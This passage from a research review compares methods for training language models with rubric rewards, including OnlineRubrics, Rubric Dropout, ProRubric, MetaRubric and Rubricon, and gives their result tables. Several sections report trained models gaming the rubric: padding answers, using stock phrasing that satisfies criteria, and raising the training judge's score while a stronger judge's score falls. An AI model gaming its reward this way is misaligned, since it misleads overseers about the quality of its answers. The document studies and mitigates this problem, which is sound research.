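Rezaei and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model that Mahmoud and colleagues later used, on 1,500 general prompts and separately on 1,864 expert questions in science and mathematics. People wrote the original rubrics, which had about 10 criteria per general prompt and 18 per expert question. The first three columns of the table show win rates after the general training, and the last shows accuracy after the expert training. Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval both compare whole answers.

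| Training reward | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, corrected for length | Arena-Hard | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rubric training | 30.0% | 28.2% | 50.0% | 34.7% |
| Human-written rubric | 46.4% | 28.0% | 52.4% | 36.2% |
| Same, plus fixed general criteria | 44.4% | 30.3% | 53.8% | 36.6% |
| Same, plus criteria from single answers | 48.1% | 29.4% | 51.1% | 33.6% |
| OnlineRubrics, control from before training | 54.0% | 31.5% | 55.7% | 37.6% |
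| OnlineRubrics, control from previous step | 55.0% | 30.4% | 56.5% | 38.1% |

The researchers report gains of up to 8% over the human-written rubric alone. The largest is on AlpacaEval, where the win rate rose from 46.4% to 55.0%. When corrected for length, that gain was at most 3.5 points, so longer answers may account for much of it. A gain of 1.9 points on GPQA-Diamond is about four of its 198 questions.

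The third and fourth rows are ablations, versions of the method with one part changed. Adding the same general criteria to every prompt helped less than comparing answers. Letting the extractor read one answer at a time also helped less, and it left GPQA-Diamond accuracy below its starting point. These results suggest that comparing answers is useful, but it didn't always do better. On held-out expert questions, criteria from single answers gave a win rate of 57.1% against the starting model, while the two OnlineRubrics versions gave 56.5% and 61.0%.

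Some of the new criteria name qualities that the medical rubrics neglected. One, for example, requires the answer to avoid "over-specification and over-enumeration". But the extractor can also strengthen the incentive to write long answers. For a question about making a chemical from glyoxal, the version with the original model as control added 13 criteria worth 43 points. Most of them require more content, such as a purification strategy, an economic analysis and advice on scaling up. Only one, worth 3 points, requires a concise answer.

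The benchmark gains are indirect evidence that the method finds missing qualities. A more direct test would be to delete a known criterion from a rubric and check whether the extractor restores it, much as Feng and colleagues checked whether their method recovered known concepts from hospital notes.

### Hiding criteria at random

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) left the rubric unchanged and tried to make it harder to exploit. To measure exploitation, they first trained Qwen3-8B on medical rubrics in the ordinary way. Every 20 steps, the training judge (GPT-4o-mini) and a stronger model (Claude Sonnet 4.6) scored its answers to 1,000 prompts from HealthBench-Hard.

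The training judge's and the stronger judge's scores both rose at first. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. In science, the stronger judge's score fell more than 21 points from its peak.

At every step, their remedy leaves a new random share of each prompt's criteria out of the reward, always keeping at least three. All 16 answers to a prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable. A stock opening that satisfies "well organised" then earns nothing when that criterion is left out. The table shows the stronger judge's scores.

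| Criteria hidden | Medicine, peak | Medicine, steps 400–600 | Science, peak | Science, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| About 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
| About 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropout mainly slowed the decline after the peak. In medicine, stopping ordinary training at step 240 would have given a score of 31.2%, better than the 30.1% that the best dropout run averaged later. But to know when to stop, a developer has to check with the stronger judge, which costs about 20 times as much per word as the training judge. Dropout costs almost nothing, so it could be useful when the developer can't afford regular checks.

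With 60% of the criteria hidden, the late medical score was 27.7%, slightly below the run without dropout, probably because the remaining criteria no longer covered enough of what makes an answer good. POW3R, a method that gives more weight to criteria on which the sampled answers differ most, scored even lower, at 27.0%. Yang and colleagues suspect that it concentrates training on the criteria that the model is learning to exploit.

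Rubrics often repeat a requirement in different words, which weakens dropout. If three criteria state the same requirement and each has a 50% chance of being hidden, all three are hidden together only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried Block Dropout, which groups criteria with similar wording and hides each group as a unit. This raised the late scores by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points. The largest gain is doubtful because it comes from the later of two pairs of runs in one setting, and in the earlier pair Block Dropout scored 1.1 points lower than ordinary dropout. The other settings had only one run of each method.

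Dropout can't add a missing criterion, because it only selects from the existing list. In the heartburn example, there are 20 ways to keep three of the six criteria. The long, repetitive answer scores higher in 16 of them, the short one scores higher in 3, and they tie in one. None of the 20 penalizes repetition, because no criterion mentions it. On average, hiding half of the criteria halves the difference in points between the two answers, and the training algorithm then rescales that difference.

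The stronger judge applies HealthBench's written criteria more accurately, but its scores can also miss a quality that those criteria leave out.

### Criteria that must hold together

Easy criteria can compensate for a serious failure even when experts write the rubric. Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, examined 60 human-written rubrics for office and programming tasks. They had a language model play five experts per task and vote on which criteria were essential. On average, an answer could fail one essential criterion and keep up to 95% of its score. Of the 48 rubrics where they could compare the weights with the votes, 10 gave more points to the less essential criteria. These figures depend on how well the simulated experts match real ones.

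*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* proposes a repair called ProRubric, which uses protocol-level rubrics. Before training, a language model sorts each prompt's criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of the task. In an emergency consultation, these might be ruling out dangerous causes, choosing tests and deciding where the patient should go next. A group earns its points only if the answer meets all of its criteria:

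R = Σ w̃ₖ s̃ₖ / Σ w̃ₖ

Here w̃ₖ is the combined weight of the criteria in group k, and s̃ₖ is 1 if they all hold and 0 otherwise.

Suppose one group in the heartburn rubric contains the criteria on seeing a doctor, plain language and false statements, and the other contains those on foods, antacids and raising the bed. Each group is worth 10 points. The short answer earns only the first group's points and the long answer earns only the second's, so both score 0.5 instead of 0.65 and 0.90. The long answer can no longer make up for its false statements by meeting other criteria in the first group, but it can still do so by meeting all the criteria in the second.

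ProRubric also gives each group a failure clause, a condition such as delaying urgent care that cancels the group's points whatever else the answer contains. These clauses can name problems that the original list left out. If the second heartburn group had a clause against burying the advice in repetition, the long answer would score 0. In an experiment with edited answers, recommending a needless high-risk test raised the standard reward by 0.3 points on a 100-point scale but lowered ProRubric's by 5.8.

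On the physicians' criteria for appropriateness, ProRubric recovered 10.8 of the 28.1 points that Qwen3-4B lost under the standard sum. Qwen3-8B scored 45.8 instead of 29.5. The smaller model's ordinary HealthBench score was also higher, at 35.0 instead of 32.1. Removing the failure clauses lowered its appropriateness score by 2.3 points, so they contributed only a small part of the gain. Giving partial credit within groups lowered that score by only 0.5. All-or-nothing scoring therefore doesn't seem essential, as long as the reward doesn't credit each criterion separately.

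The smaller model still finished well below its untrained level. Points from different groups still add up, so a response can score higher by adding material. But the decline was slower. In a separate set of runs, 50 steps of standard training lowered appropriateness from 55.8 to 35.9, while the ProRubric score was still 50.3. By the end, the ProRubric score had fallen to 35.3.

The same experiments also suggest a different fix. When the researchers trained the smaller model to imitate sample answers supplied with the rubric dataset, without any rubric reward, appropriateness rose by 12 points, to 66.3. However, performance fell elsewhere, including by about 5 points on GPQA-Diamond.

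### Credit only for what the answer contains

Rubrics sometimes fail because the judge applies a listed criterion too generously. *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) gives the example of a patient who asks how often to have check-ups after receiving a stent. One criterion requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The answer only notes that guidelines vary by region, but the judge gives it credit.

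To find out how common this is, they took 1,000 answers that had earned credit for a criterion and had a language model delete the content the criterion required. The judges still often gave credit, GPT-4o-mini in 82.0% of cases and GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. When the model deleted only generic statements, they gave credit in 93.1% and 95.0% of cases, respectively. The required content therefore affected the verdict much less than it should have.

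MetaRubric's judge gives each criterion three scores between 0 and 1, for whether the answer satisfies the requirement, whether it contains the required information or action, and whether the available evidence supports it. The lowest of the three becomes the criterion's score. An answer with scores of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.8 gets 0.1, so a generous overall impression can't make up for missing content.

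Two other parts of the reward apply to the whole answer. One caps the reward if the answer makes unsupported claims anywhere, including outside the listed criteria. The other multiplies it by (1 + Q)/2, where Q is the lowest score for relevance, coherence and concision. An answer with a concision score of 0 loses half its reward. MetaRubric thus names several qualities that ordinary rubrics often omit, but they are the same for every prompt.

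The rubric itself changes between stages of training, in two ways:

- *Reweighting* raises the weights of groups of criteria that the model fails more often than average, without letting a minor criterion outweigh a more important one of the same type.
- *Revision* clarifies a criterion's wording. "Considers the patient's location" might become "asks for the patient's location". Fan and Yoon accept a change only if it brings the judge closer to a panel of reference judges and a separate review finds that the requirement is still the same.

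The review is a sensible safeguard, since without it the rubric could drift towards whatever the model already does. It also prevents revisions from adding a missing requirement. During training, the method revised 4,727 of the 10,448 HealthBench criteria.

On PubMedQA, a test of questions about medical research abstracts, MetaRubric beat a standard training algorithm with a fixed judge by 6.0 to 20.4 percentage points, depending on the model. Fan and Yoon also tried three newer algorithms, and MetaRubric beat the best of these by only 1.8, 0.2 and 1.2 points. The 0.2-point lead amounts to one question on the 500-question test. Each configuration had one run, so the smaller differences could easily be chance.

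On HealthBench-Hard, Qwen3-4B scored 8.83 before training, 10.56 after standard training and 13.02 after training with MetaRubric. When Fan and Yoon retrained the original model on MetaRubric's final rubric and kept it fixed, the model scored 9.04. They suggest that the order of the changes matters, because criteria emphasised late in training may not suit a model that is just starting. That is plausible, but one run can't establish it. Whatever the explanation, the final rubric doesn't look like an improved list that other developers could simply reuse.

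### Writing a fuller list before training

It is hard to tell what a rubric lacks by reading it. Aich and colleagues deleted half of the criteria from each of the 60 rubrics, and the simulated experts rated the remaining criteria about as essential as before, because they judged only what was there. A classifier could identify this and seven other kinds of damage with 75.0% accuracy, but only by comparing each damaged rubric with the original, and the writer of a new rubric has no complete version to compare it with.

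Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Rubricon*, therefore search actively for gaps. A language model drafts five rubrics for a prompt, and the system selects the one whose criteria best separate a strong model's answers from a weak model's. It then looks for missing criteria in four ways:

- It borrows useful criteria from the other four drafts.
- It breaks the prompt into separate requests and checks that the rubric covers each one.
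- It has a model write a deliberately bad answer that the rubric might miss. A reviewer model that sees only the task and the answer lists the flaws.
- It has a model write an answer that meets every criterion, and the reviewer lists what is still missing.

The last two methods create a case in which an answer may satisfy the rubric but still be poor, and then try to name the problem. Unlike OnlineRubrics, they don't depend on the missing quality appearing as a difference between two sampled answers, but the reviewer still has to notice what is missing.

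Tkachenko and colleagues ranked eight models' answers with the generated rubrics and with rubrics written by experts. Averaged over four benchmarks, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.428, compared with 0.393 for the best earlier method. Each benchmark counted equally, although they ranged from 28 to 1,704 tasks. In the first round of additions and pruning, the correlation rose from 0.364 to 0.408, and about three quarters of that gain came from the last two search methods. Agreement with people's direct preferences was 59.8%, compared with 59.3% for the best alternative, a difference well within the margin of error.

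The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B with these rubrics on 1,204 HealthBench prompts and tested it on 500 others using the physicians' criteria. It scored 4.5% higher than the same model trained with rubrics from the best earlier method.

Rubricon's pruning step could remove criteria for some of the qualities that the medical rubrics lacked. It deletes a criterion if the weak model's answers meet it noticeably more often than the strong model's. That is a reasonable sign of a bad criterion, but if the weak model writes shorter answers, the step could also delete a criterion on brevity. Tkachenko and colleagues don't report whether this happened.

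A search can also find the right criterion and then discard it. In *The Coverage Selection Gap*, Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) studied rubrics for legal and business reviews of companies, using 16 tasks to develop their method and four to test it. Senior professionals had written 58 to 73 criteria for each test task. The method generated 336 to 478 candidate criteria per task, which covered 87.6% of the professionals' criteria.

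A rubric with hundreds of criteria is impractical, so the method ranks the candidate criteria and keeps the top ones. The table shows how many of the professionals' criteria the selected criteria covered. For comparison, the last column gives the coverage when the selection procedure had access to the professionals' list.

| Candidates kept | Method's own ranking | Selection using the professionals' list |
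|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.7% | 44.5% |
| 30 | 24.3% | 81.6% |
| 60 | 34.9% | 87.6% |
| 200 | 72.2% | 87.6% |

With 60 candidates, the method's ranking missed most of the relevant criteria that the method had already generated. This is partly because the ranking rule scores candidates higher when they closely resemble several others, so it tends to fill the list with variations on common requirements and rank unusual ones low. A rule that chose each candidate for what it added to the list might do much better, so the 53-point gap doesn't measure how hard selection is in general. The exact figures are also uncertain because there were only four test tasks and a language model decided which criteria matched, with no human check.

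In the same study, the search method mattered more than the number of candidates. During development, going through the contracts clause by clause raised coverage by 10 points, and following each company or person across the documents raised it by 9. Generating more candidates with the existing search methods added at most 1.5 points.
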